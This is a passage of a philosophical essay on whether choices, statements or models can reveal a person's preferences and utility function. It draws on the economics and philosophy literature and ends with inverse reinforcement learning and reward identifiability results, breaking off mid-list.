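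Hausman's other main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her, but he chose death. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make poor predictions about what she will choose to eat.

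Economists sometimes reply that they may define a technical term as they please. Romeo had a "preference" for death in their sense, they say, and they can choose another word if this one misleads outsiders. Hausman accepts their right to the definition but denies that they use it. When Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, share prices rose sharply for private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down. An economist explains this by citing what investors now believed about the prisons and their preference for higher returns. That preference is not a pattern of choice, because investors could choose which shares to buy but not what return they would get.

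Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists must describe the options as the agent believes them to be. On this approach, Romeo chose between dying and living on without Juliet, so his choice reveals nothing about eloping. Thoma adds that the description should include any feature whose believed presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. Economists then need some facts about the agent's beliefs, but they need not say what motivates the agent, and preference is still a pattern of choice.

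Beck asks why the features that change an agent's choices should go into the description when others can stay out. The obvious explanation is that the agent cares about them. In that case, economists who follow Thoma's rule look for the same facts as they would under a rule that mentions preferences openly, and only the label differs. This is a fair point, but if the two rules pick out the same facts, the behavioural one loses nothing by its wording. An experimenter can also vary a feature and see whether the choice changes without having any view about why. The concession about beliefs is a more serious problem for the view. Choices alone do not show what Romeo believed, and inferring it from what he did requires an assumption about what he wanted.

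### When the menu changes the choice

Sen's cases raise a problem even for people with no false beliefs. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. So she chooses nothing over an apple from the smaller menu, and an apple over nothing from the larger, which violates the weak axiom. In another of his cases, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the extra option. Neither person seems confused, and each could explain the choice in a sentence.

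The standard reply is to describe the options more fully. The guest turned down *the last apple*, but from the fuller bowl she would have taken *an apple that leaves one for somebody else*. These are different options, so she has not reversed herself. The reply is good in her case, but nothing limits it to that case. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Jack's preferences are no longer cyclic if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are different options. Redescribing the options would also remove the inconsistency in the choices of the collector who paid thirty cents to get her own stamp back, and of the buyer of A and B, who could have wanted A-at-those-prices. If every inconsistency can be removed this way, nobody can fail the consistency test, so passing it reveals nothing.

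Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hausman quotes, proposes treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Manners give the guest a reason to distinguish the last apple from the others, but Jack needs a reason of his own. This proposal requires a view about what it is rational to care about, which Samuelson's axiom was supposed to do without. Thoma's rule avoids judging anyone's reasons, but it is lenient. If the presence of z on the menu changes what Jack does, then under the rule z seems to become part of the description of his options, so he passes the test. Economists who study shoppers settle the question by assuming that prices affect which bundles a person can afford but not how much she wants them. This assumption about what motivates people is usually reasonable,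 but it doesn't fit a customer who buys a perfume because it is expensive.

### Whether a pattern of choice can explain a choice

In Dietrich and List's example, the ordinary explanation of why Franz left his office for Starbucks is that he wanted coffee and believed that Starbucks had some and his office had none. If preferring coffee is just choosing it, then citing his desire for coffee amounts to saying that he chose coffee because he chose it.

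The economist Ian Little answered this in 1949 with an analogy, which Thoma quotes. Cartographers make a map of England from nothing but the terrain, and yet "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England." Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, recommends a related account, on which we can explain something by fitting it into a pattern that covers many cases and need not cite causes. Franz's trip then makes sense as one instance of what he does on many mornings. From this explanation, a colleague who expected Franz at his desk learns that he is often out at ten, but she doesn't learn what would keep him in.

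Defenders have also tried to show that patterns of choice can be causes. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X, while leaving everything else that affects Y alone, would change Y. Beck tests this on an agent who chooses coffee over tea and, as the independence axiom requires, a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If preference is choice, the intervention must change her first choice to tea without changing what produces it, as when someone keeps moving a man's hat so that he picks up the wrong one. Whatever disposed her to choose coffee is still in place, so she will still choose the toss for coffee. She would switch to the toss for tea as well only if the intervention changed what produces both choices. A behaviourist could insist that no one can change the choice without changing what produces it, but Beck sees little difference between that position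 and functionalism.

A behaviourist could instead stop treating preferences as causes and say that the circumstances cause the choice. Beck replies with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else on the street gave. A behaviourist can distinguish them by what they would do if they expected others to contribute. But an observer who knows about Tony's regret can tell which of them to approach before either has behaved differently, and Beck thinks the behaviourist has no plain explanation of why regret should be relevant. The behaviourist can reply that other people who felt such regret have tended to give later. That seems to justify the prediction but explain little about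 why it works.

In her 2021 paper, Thoma uses the demand for explanation against her opponents. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, and explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. This explanation cites only simple wants, but to fit both mornings into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to rank options like "coffee, with no meeting, when there is enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people form attitudes to such detailed options before choosing. If they don't, the preferences in the theory are not the mental states that explain her choices, and it is simpler to treat those preferences as summaries of what she chooses.

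Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious. The mechanism that makes Thoma drink coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings can itself be the preference, even if part of it is inactive on most mornings. Attributing a preference to her then rules out some mechanisms but not others. Suppose someone watched her only on quiet days and assigned coffee the higher utility on every occasion. This utility function would fit all the observed choices but would be false as a claim about the mechanism, as her choice of tea before the next meeting would show. The example counts against identifying preference with actual choices. It doesn't count against Thoma's own version, which includes the choices she would make, because that version also implies that the function is wrong about meeting days. Hausman replies to the coffee case more simply that every theory of this kind idealises by treating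 rankings as independent of context, and that people's actual choices are described no more finely than the wants behind them.

In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) defends mainstream microeconomics on different grounds. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. A chess player takes this stance when she says that the computer wants her queen. On this approach, we attribute beliefs and preferences together, as parts of one interpretation of a pattern of behaviour, so Romeo's mistake about Juliet is not a problem. However, we can no longer hope to infer preferences from choices one at a time, which was much of the original appeal.

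### Speech as behaviour

The customer who chose coffee over tea probably did so by speaking. Diners, voters in a voice vote and bidders at an auction all choose with words, so a theory of choice has to include spoken choices. Hausman counts "verbal behavior" as part of the evidence economists use to infer preferences, and treats this as undisputed.

A strict behaviourist can count an utterance as an act like any other. If a man tells a pollster that he cares about the people of the year 3011, he has chosen to say so when he could have said something else or hung up. That choice reveals a preference for saying it, perhaps because he wants the pollster to think well of him, but an observer learns nothing from it about how he ranks outcomes for the people of 3011.

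To infer more from the man's answer, the observer has to assume that he understood the question, means what other speakers mean, and is trying to tell the truth. Thoma's concession about beliefs might cover the man's understanding of the question, but it doesn't cover his sincerity, because that depends on his motives, and she wanted economists to stay silent about motives.

A defender can avoid this problem by treating answers as evidence of what people will choose. If households that say they would pay $30 to protect a coast usually vote for the programme when they would actually have to pay, an economist can use their answers to predict their votes without a theory of sincerity. The answers need not be true. If an agent always takes the option it has just described as worse, anyone who knows this can still use its statements to predict its choices.

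On this account, preference can still be a pattern of choice, but choices are no longer the only evidence of it. PhilGoetz then could not dismiss people's statements about the future just because they are statements. He would have to show that they predict people's choices badly, and there are few choices to check them against when the outcomes are a thousand years away.

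## The view that preferences are states of mind behind both words and choices

A woman buys a packet of cigarettes every morning but tells her sister every Sunday that she wants to quit. She would prefer quitting if her statements settled what she values, but smoking if her purchases did. Mentalists think neither settles it. They hold that a preference is a real state of mind that helps cause both what she says and what she buys. Her statements and purchases are therefore evidence of her utility function, but they don't define it, and either can mislead. Mentalists disagree, however, about what kind of state a preference is, and so about what this woman prefers.

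### Preference as a total evaluation

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because the person ranks the alternatives as she understands them, even if she is mistaken. It is total because it includes everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Jill might rank one holiday higher for her own enjoyment and another higher for its benefit to her uncle. Both rankings are partial, and her preference is the ranking that combines them with whatever else matters to her. Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a total ranking need not be careful and may rest on a whim that she abandons when she thinks again.

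Hausman derives the definition from how economists use preferences. They assume that people choose what they most prefer among the options they believe they have. If preferences left out moral commitments, people could choose against their preferences out of duty, and the assumption would fail. In everyday speech, a man may say he would prefer to stay at home but has promised to go out. If he goes because of the promise, he prefers going in Hausman's sense.

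The smoker goes into the shop knowing that she could walk past it, so by Hausman's definition her total evaluation at that moment favours the cigarettes. What she tells her sister may still be true of a partial ranking, such as a ranking by health. It may also be true of whether she would rather be a smoker next year, which no single purchase decides. For the options in front of her, Hausman therefore gives her choices almost as much authority as Samuelson did. But he also says that the standard model of choice is uninformative when the question is how desires, intentions and self-command interact, which seems to be the question in her case.

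Hausman still differs from Samuelson over outcomes that an agent cannot choose, as in Darcy's case, and he thinks economists need preferences over such outcomes to make predictions. A voter's past votes between two candidates help predict her vote between two new ones only because they are evidence of which policies and personalities she likes. Hausman also argues that defining preference by hypothetical choices still involves mental states. Someone who would choose toast over bran flakes *if she believed* both were available has a disposition that depends on a belief, and he counts such a disposition as a mental state.

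In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner objects that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference and that Hausman's is wrong anyway. Part of his complaint is that nobody could weigh every consideration about every alternative. Hausman agrees, but replies that complete and consistent rankings are an idealisation that works tolerably well for a buyer choosing among a few cars, and that "total" describes what a ranking includes rather than how anyone arrived at it. He grants that some of his earlier wording invited the misreading. His reply answers the complaint about weighing but not the claim that economists can do without a definition. Someone predicting car sales probably can, but a definition becomes useful when words and purchases conflict, because an observer then has to decide what they are evidence of.

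### The comparison with electrons

Dietrich and List argue for preferences the way physicists argue for electrons. Nobody has seen an electron, but physicists believe in electrons because their best theory of the vapour trails in a cloud chamber requires them. Similarly, the best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences and something that plays the role of beliefs. In any normal science, researchers provisionally treat whatever their best theory requires as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Economics is a normal science, so economists should provisionally treat preferences as real.

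The argument works even for an economist who admits only choices as evidence, just as archaeologists have only pots, pans and ruins as evidence but theorize about how people lived. Dietrich and List would admit more evidence, including verbal reports, and they use a variant of Sen's polite guest to show why it helps. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one, and when the large one is gone he takes the small one. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or avoiding the biggest apple on offer because he dislikes having it. These explanations imply the same choices at the table, but they differ in what he would say if he answered truthfully, and perhaps in what he would do when eating alone.

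The smoker's purchases also have several possible explanations. She may enjoy smoking and tell her sister what her sister wants to hear. She may want to quit and give in to a craving, or she may have decided that any attempt would fail. Dietrich and List's argument implies that there is a right explanation and that asking her is a legitimate way to look for it, although the argument does not establish which explanation is right.

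People regularly break the axioms of expected utility theory, so a sceptic can invoke the exception for theories that researchers have reason to doubt. Dietrich and List answer that the newer, more psychological theories also contain preferences and beliefs, and that an idealised model can still describe something real, as a physicist's simplified model of a planet does. Their answer supports the claim that people have preferences of some kind, but gives much less support to the claim that anything in their heads has the exact structure of a utility function. The comparison with physics also makes preferences look better established than they are. Physicists who measure the electron's charge by unrelated methods get the same number, but an observer who asks the smoker what she prefers and then watches what she buys gets opposite answers.

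Philosophers who accept that preferences are real can still disagree about what utility is. Lara Buchak, quoted by Ralph Wedgwood, describes the idea that a utility function corresponds to a "real mental state" which preferences only help us discover. On this view, the hot man's indifference between a shower and a 70% chance of a swim is evidence of some further quantity in his mind, and his caution about gambles might make that evidence misleading. Wedgwood takes utility to be only a measure of how strongly an agent prefers one prospect to another, so for him there is no further quantity to discover.

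### Dispositions and changed circumstances

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, Guala (2019) argues that preferences are dispositions, like the fragility of glass, which people knew about long before anyone could explain why glass breaks. An agent with a preference is disposed to choose in a certain way, given certain beliefs and circumstances. Guala denies that preferences have to be mental, because different mechanisms can produce the same disposition.

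In one of his examples, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza and later refuses it three times. The first time his stomach turns, the second time he remembers the illness and decides against it, and the third time he avoids it out of habit. In another, the three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates Smith–Jones–Brown, Brown–Smith–Jones and Jones–Brown–Smith. When they vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form a cycle although no member's do, and to remove it the university would have to change its voting rule, not anyone's psychology. Even hermit crabs have preferences in this sense, since crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

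Dietrich and List could call all these dispositions mental on their functionalist view. Guala thinks this settles little, because no single science of the mind explains both committees and crabs. Hausman accepts Guala's point and limits his own account to human beings. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "mental", and Guala can agree that the smoker's disposition has a psychological explanation.

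His test for a preference is whether behaviour responds to costs and benefits. He remarks that a cocaine habit that did not respond to cost at all would fall outside the theory of choice, though even addicts' demand is rarely that unresponsive. Suppose the smoker buys fewer cigarettes when the price doubles, and would enrol on a course if she came to believe that such courses work. Her smoking then reflects a preference, given what she now believes, but she also has a disposition to quit that her present beliefs stop her from acting on. Her purchases and her statements could each be good evidence of a different part of what she is disposed to do.

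A contributor to LessWrong proposed a similar standard for claims about a person's actual values. Such a claim should predict what the person would do both in her present situation and in substantially different ones, such as when she has other information or expects the people around her to behave differently. A friend who says the smoker really wants to quit should be able to name conditions under which she would, such as hearing that everyone in her office will stop on the same day, while a cynic should predict that she would keep smoking regardless. The standard also applies to PhilGoetz's observation that few people act as if they care about the future. Some people who don't act that way may still care, but expect nobody else to contribute or expect nothing they do to last. If they would give once those expectations changed, their present inaction is weak evidence of indifference.

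One difficulty is that new circumstances can change a preference instead of revealing it. After three months without nicotine, the smoker may have no wish for a cigarette, but this is weak evidence of what she wanted before. Anyone who uses the standard therefore needs a theory of which changes leave preferences unchanged, and choices alone do not provide one.

### The best interpretation of everything a person does

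In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from these alone what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to offer a practical method, and he answered with a set of principles drawn from common sense. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions maximise his expected utility. They should also be ones that a person with his history could reasonably have. When he speaks, he should mostly be trying to say what is true in the language the interpreter attributes to him.

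Donald Davidson took up a similar problem in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). An interpreter who cannot take a speaker's beliefs for granted has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and Davidson saw a parallel in decision theory, where theorists derive probabilities and utilities together from one set of preferences. Interpretivists, whose view grew out of this work, think an agent's utility function is whichever one, combined with a set of beliefs, makes the best sense of everything the agent does and says.

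At the first step of the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter gives speech no special weight and explains the sounds Karl makes along with the rest of his behaviour. But Lewis also proposed that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive. He thought there should be a matching principle for desires but did not quite see how to state it. The reason may be that a sincere statement primarily expresses a belief. When the smoker says that she wants to quit, she shows that she *believes* she wants to quit, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can be wrong about what they want.

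An interpreter who attributes to the smoker a strong desire to smoke can explain the daily packets but not the patches, and one who attributes a strong desire to quit has the reverse problem. Lewis allowed for cases like this, in which no interpretation fits all the principles, several compromises do equally well, and nothing further settles which is correct. He mentioned "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible example. Of the accounts so far, only this one implies that the smoker may have no definite preference, however much evidence anyone collects.

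Lewis later moved away from this picture. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis was never an interpretivist in Davidson's sense, because he took desires to be inner states with typical causes and effects in creatures of a given kind. On this view, Karl can desire fame even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour would leave that desire out, because he is in the state that typically makes human beings seek fame. Likewise, the smoker may want to quit even though she never has, because she is in the state that leads other people to quit.

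This view lets people who trust sincere statements explain, as they could not before, how a stated preference can be real and yet fail to guide action. It does not help them with the imagined agent that always acts against its word, unless the same inner state does lead to action in other agents of its kind.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that decision theory can do what interpretivists need it to do. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects: it leaves open several incompatible sets of beliefs, it demands more consistency than people have, or it relies on information that an interpreter could not get from physical facts. Lewis declared that if two different interpretations perfectly fitted all the principles found so far, this would prove only that philosophers had not yet found them all. He called this a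 credo and gave no argument for it.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others doubt that people always have a preference before they are asked about it. They hold that people often construct one when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, which would explain why the same person can choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. On this view, the smoker forms one preference on Sunday, with her worried sister in front of her, and another on Monday at the counter. Each is a real state of mind and helps to cause what she says or does next. But neither comes from a lasting ranking, so there may be no utility function behind both for an observer to recover.

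AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looks for something more stable in people's models of themselves. He and Sören Mindermann had shown that nobody can infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about its irrationality. On LessWrong, Armstrong asked how people can nevertheless catch one another claiming values they do not have. Such speakers hesitate or grimace like other liars, which is odd if nobody could check their claims. Armstrong explains this by proposing that each person has a model of their own values, and that this model defines those values. People use the same model to interpret others, and because their models are broadly alike, they tend to agree about who values what. He suggested training an AI system to detect lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values, on the assumption that the two kinds of lie are similar.

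A commenter objected that most people who claim values they lack believe what they are saying. Someone who thinks of herself as kind to animals, and overlooks her own conduct, has no reason to grimace and would pass a lie detector test. Armstrong could accept this result, because by his definition she values animals if her model of herself says she does. He would then have to say that a smoker who sees herself as valuing quitting does value it, even if she keeps buying cigarettes. This is close to the view that statements determine values, except that a person could still misreport her model of herself.

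Choice blindness is a problem for defining a preference by the person's self-model. After the card trick, some participants believed they had preferred a face they had rejected a minute earlier. By this definition, the trick reversed their preference, but in Singapore, people's later ratings still favoured the face they had actually chosen.

### Telling a stored preference from a constructed one

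If a person has a stored preference, she should give much the same answer when the question is reworded or asked again some weeks later. Her answers should also predict her choices in another setting. If she instead constructs her preferences, details of the question that have nothing to do with the options should change her answers.

Much of the case that preferences are constructed comes from experiments in which people prefer A to B in one condition and B to A in another. That is weak evidence when people hardly care which they get, because a slight nudge can then reverse a ranking that existed all along. Vosgerau and Peer (2019), in *Extreme Malleability of Preferences*, reported a more extreme effect, in which people judged the same uncertain prospect good in one condition and bad in another. This is a better test because it doesn't involve a second option that people might value almost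 equally. But a slight nudge could also reverse the judgment if the prospect is worth almost nothing to the person, so the size of the change matters as well as whether the judgment changes from good to bad.

Some of the familiar evidence has not held up. In the attraction effect, people supposedly move towards an option when the experimenter adds a third that is similar but worse. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* lists failures to replicate this effect, along with failures to replicate the effect of describing an option as something to acquire or something to forfeit. As its title indicates, the paper is about why context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they say they would pay, so it does not dismiss context altogether. Slovic would expect a gap of that sort between two ways of asking.

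*Preference Discovery* cites Charles Plott's 1996 suggestion that unstable choices in the laboratory may settle down with feedback. People discovering preferences they already had would behave this way, but so would people forming a habit. An experimenter could try to distinguish these explanations by giving two similar groups opposite early experiences with the same goods. The results would favour discovery if the groups later converged, and construction if each group settled near where it had started.

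In *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) ran two experiments that measured how much people valued various foods and then had them choose between pairs. Ratings with nothing at stake predicted the choices better than the prices people offered when real money was involved, and no worse than ratings that had consequences. So something carried over from the ratings to the choices, but it may have been the memory of a preference that participants formed while rating the foods. The Singapore study is more persuasive on this point because people's original preferences were still there two weeks after the swaps.

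The smoker's sister could run a rough test by noting what the smoker says about quitting to a doctor, to a colleague who smokes and to a stranger, before the first cigarette of the day and after the last. If the answer stays the same, and the smoker opens the patches in the weeks when she says most firmly that she wants to quit, then she probably has a lasting preference for quitting that her purchases don't show. If the answer depends on who is asking, she may want to quit only at certain times, mainly on Sundays.

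## Whether choices can single out one utility function

Suppose the smoker's preferences never shifted with the company she was in, and an observer could see what she would choose in every situation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would let the observer work out her utility function, apart from its zero and unit, if she made no mistakes and the outcomes and probabilities of her gambles were already specified. But with a real person, the observer has to use the same choices to infer her utility function, what she believes, how she sees her options and where she goes wrong.

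### Belief and desire in one bet

A man is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $3 if it stays dry. He may think rain is 75% likely and value a dollar equally in either weather, in which case the tickets are level because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Or he may think rain is only 50% likely but value a dollar three times as much when it rains, perhaps because he would need a taxi. The tickets are then level because 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 0.5 × 1 × 3. (The sums are small enough to treat three dollars as worth three times as much as one.)

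On the second explanation his utility is state-dependent, which means that the same outcome has a different utility in different states of the world. No further bet on the weather can rule this out. Let p be the probabilities and u the utility function in the first explanation. For any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

An observer can therefore replace p with q and multiply all utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) without changing the expected utility of any bet. For the man with the tickets, the multipliers are 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, which gives the factor of three.

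Savage derived an agent's probabilities from its choices, so he needed to exclude state-dependence. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains that two of his postulates exclude only some forms of it. One requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which rules out a man who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain and the reverse in the sun. The other requires that the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. A man who values every dollar three times as much in the rain satisfies both postulates, because he prefers $2 to $1 in any weather and the size of the prize never changes which event he bets on. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are therefore unique only if one also assumes that utility is the same in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni's remark that this convention "lacks choice-behavioral implications".

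The convention can yield different probabilities from the same choices, depending on how an observer applies it, as Baccelli shows with currencies. Say an investor is indifferent between winning $1,000 if the government survives a vote and winning $1,000 if it falls. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value to her in both cases infers that she gives the government a 50% chance of surviving. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the government survives and half a euro if it falls. The prizes are then worth 1,000 and 500 euros, and an observer who assumes instead that a euro has the same value in both cases infers that she gives the government a one-third chance. Her beliefs can't depend on which currency an observer uses, so at least one observer is wrong, and her choices don't show which.

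Someone who only wants to predict the man's bets doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because both predict the same bets. They also predict the same bets after he hears a forecast, as long as they agree on how likely he thinks that forecast is in each kind of weather. But a friend who has to choose for him does need to know. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 50%, and can buy him a ticket that pays $2 if it rains or one that pays $3 if it stays dry. If he values money equally in both kinds of weather, the dry ticket has the higher expected utility, by 1.5 to 1. If he values money three times as much when it rains, the rain ticket does, by 3 to 1.5.

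An observer can reduce the difficulty by offering bets on a coin instead of the weather. If the man is always indifferent to swapping the prizes for heads and tails, it seems safe to infer that he thinks they are equally likely, although he would make the same choices if he gave heads a chance of one third and valued every prize twice as much after heads. We dismiss this second explanation because people rarely care how a coin lands, which we knew before watching him choose.

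Some economists think choices can separate beliefs from utilities only when the agent can influence which state comes about. A patient who can exercise, diet or do neither has a different chance of recovery with each option, so one set of multipliers may not fit all three. Baccelli proves that enough independent influence of this kind leaves only one representation, and that some alternatives to expected utility theory can do the same without any influence. Both results assume that the multipliers don't change from one act to another. Choices still don't single out one utility function for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who can't influence the state, such as the weather.

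### What counts as the same option

An observer also has to decide what the agent is choosing between. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who takes an apple when she could have had a banana. She may prefer apples, but she may also have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or prefer whatever is on the left. She may even care about taking apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. To avoid prejudging what she cares about, an observer has to describe her options in great detail. But then no option ever comes up twice, so the observer can't compare one choice with another.

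With descriptions this fine, even the stamp collector's circular trades become consistent, and every sequence of choices maximises something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write down a function that always works:

R(s, a) = 1 if the agent does a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

The function doesn't help an observer predict what an agent will do next, because the observer can't assign the function's values for a new situation until the agent has acted in it.

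Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people value only bundles of goods. Under this assumption, the woman can care about having an apple, but not about what she leaves for other people. Schwarz thinks the resulting utility functions often misrepresent people's values, and that anyone who wants to know what a person truly values can't accept such a restriction. He knows of no good solution.

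Some restriction is still justified, because evidence must be able to show that a hypothesis about someone's preferences is wrong. An observer can swap the fruit to test whether position matters, and offer the woman the choice when nobody else is in the room to test whether she was being considerate. But the observer can't test every combination of features this way, because ten features that may each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of taking an apple. If each feature adds a fixed amount of utility regardless of the others, the observer has only ten amounts to estimate, but that is already an assumption about how the woman values things.

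A sensible rule is to include a feature only if it improves predictions of new choices by enough to justify the added complication, which is roughly how statisticians choose between models. This rule would exclude Monday afternoons in Paris, but it might well include being on the left if the woman reaches for the nearer fruit out of habit and does not care where it is. The rule finds descriptions that help predict choices, but we need a further assumption to connect them to what she values.

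The agent's uncertainty makes the options even harder to describe. Thoma's rule was to describe them as the agent believes them to be. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and takes the petrol. The descriptions "taking a cup of petrol" and "taking a cup of water" match his beliefs about what is on offer, but he does not prefer petrol. The rule also doesn't handle someone who only suspects that the apple is wax, since whether she takes it depends on how strongly she suspects this and how much she would mind.

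In Savage's framework, her choice is a function from states to outcomes. She gets an apple if the thing is an apple, and wax if it is wax. To work out this function, an observer needs a description of her act that fits both states, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". Schwarz doubts that such a description is always available. Someone who gives a small probability to her arms having just become paralysed can't be sure of taking anything, but that possibility should still count in her expected utility. So an observer needs to know what the agent thinks she is doing before applying the theorem, and can't learn this just by seeing which fruit she takes.

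### Different rewards for the same behaviour

AI researchers have studied a version of the question in which they fix the descriptions in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe an expert's behaviour and try to infer which reward function the expert is maximising.

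Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way to change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. If the agent multiplies the reward of each further step by a discount factor γ, the new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

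For example, an agent can be at home or in the park, and at each step it either stays or goes to the other place. It gets 1 for every step that ends in the park and 0 for every one that ends at home, and γ is 0.5. Let Φ be 0 at home and 4 in the park.

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 1 | 3 |
| Park to park | 1 | −1 |
| Park to home | 0 | −4 |
| Home to home | 0 | 0 |

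With either set of rewards, the agent does best by going to the park and staying there. Starting from home, this plan is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under the original rewards and 3 − ½ − ¼ − … = 2 under the new ones, while staying at home is worth 0 under both. Someone who watched the agent stay in the park could not tell whether it liked being there or disliked it but stayed because leaving would be worse.

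The change makes no difference because almost all of it cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends on the starting state, which the agent did not choose. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of addition is certain to preserve the best behaviour. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this still holds when one knows certain things about how the environment works.

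This ambiguity does not matter for many purposes, such as advising the agent where to go, because the two functions rank whole histories in the same way for a given starting point. They differ only in their zero, and therefore in which moments count as good. That difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether the agent is happy in the park, although a utility function does not measure happiness.

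In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much about a reward function remains unknown given unlimited data of various kinds. Perfect behaviour leaves a great deal unknown. If the reward for ending a step at home were −1,000 instead of 0, the agent would still go to the park and stay there, so its behaviour doesn't show how much worse home is than the park.

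An agent that makes random errors can reveal more. In the usual model, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is how good the action is relative to the best one and β is how reliably the agent picks better actions. If β is 1, an agent that picks the better of two actions 73% of the time values it 1 unit more, and one that picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. But 88% also fits a difference of 1 unit and a β of 2, so the observer must already know β to infer the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that when β is known, only two kinds of change to the reward leave the agent's choices the same. One is adding a potential, and the other is moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average reward.

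Moving reward in this way can matter when the world changes. Suppose a bus takes its passengers to the beach half the time and to a museum the other half, and a passenger values the ride at 5. She may value each destination at 5, or the beach at 10 and the museum at 0. We can't tell which from her choices about this bus. If the company then starts a direct service to the museum, whether she should take it depends on which function is hers. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function inferred in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong wherever another environment works differently. Observing the agent in many environments reduces the ambiguity, at least if the agent's errors follow a known formula, because the potentials and averages have to fit in all of them.

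### Goals and mistakes

People's errors don't follow a known formula, and many are systematic. If an observer treats all errors as random, a mistake that someone repeats every day looks like a strong preference. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume nothing about how well a person pursues her goals. They describe her with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour, biases included. To give the observer every advantage, they suppose he already knows her policy π, a complete rule for what she does in each situation. Watching her can teach him nothing more, so he only has to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

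Every reward function passes this test. Suppose the observer guesses that the woman wants above all to lose money. He can pair that goal with a planner that produces π whatever goal it receives, and the pair fits everything she does. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, since the planner's output need not depend on the goal in any of them. If an assistant has to act for her without knowing her goal, then whatever he does, she might have a goal for which his loss is at least half the largest possible.

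Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function gives π, so a program for any pair is nearly a program for π, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only π and a few extra lines of code:

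- a planner that follows π regardless of reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
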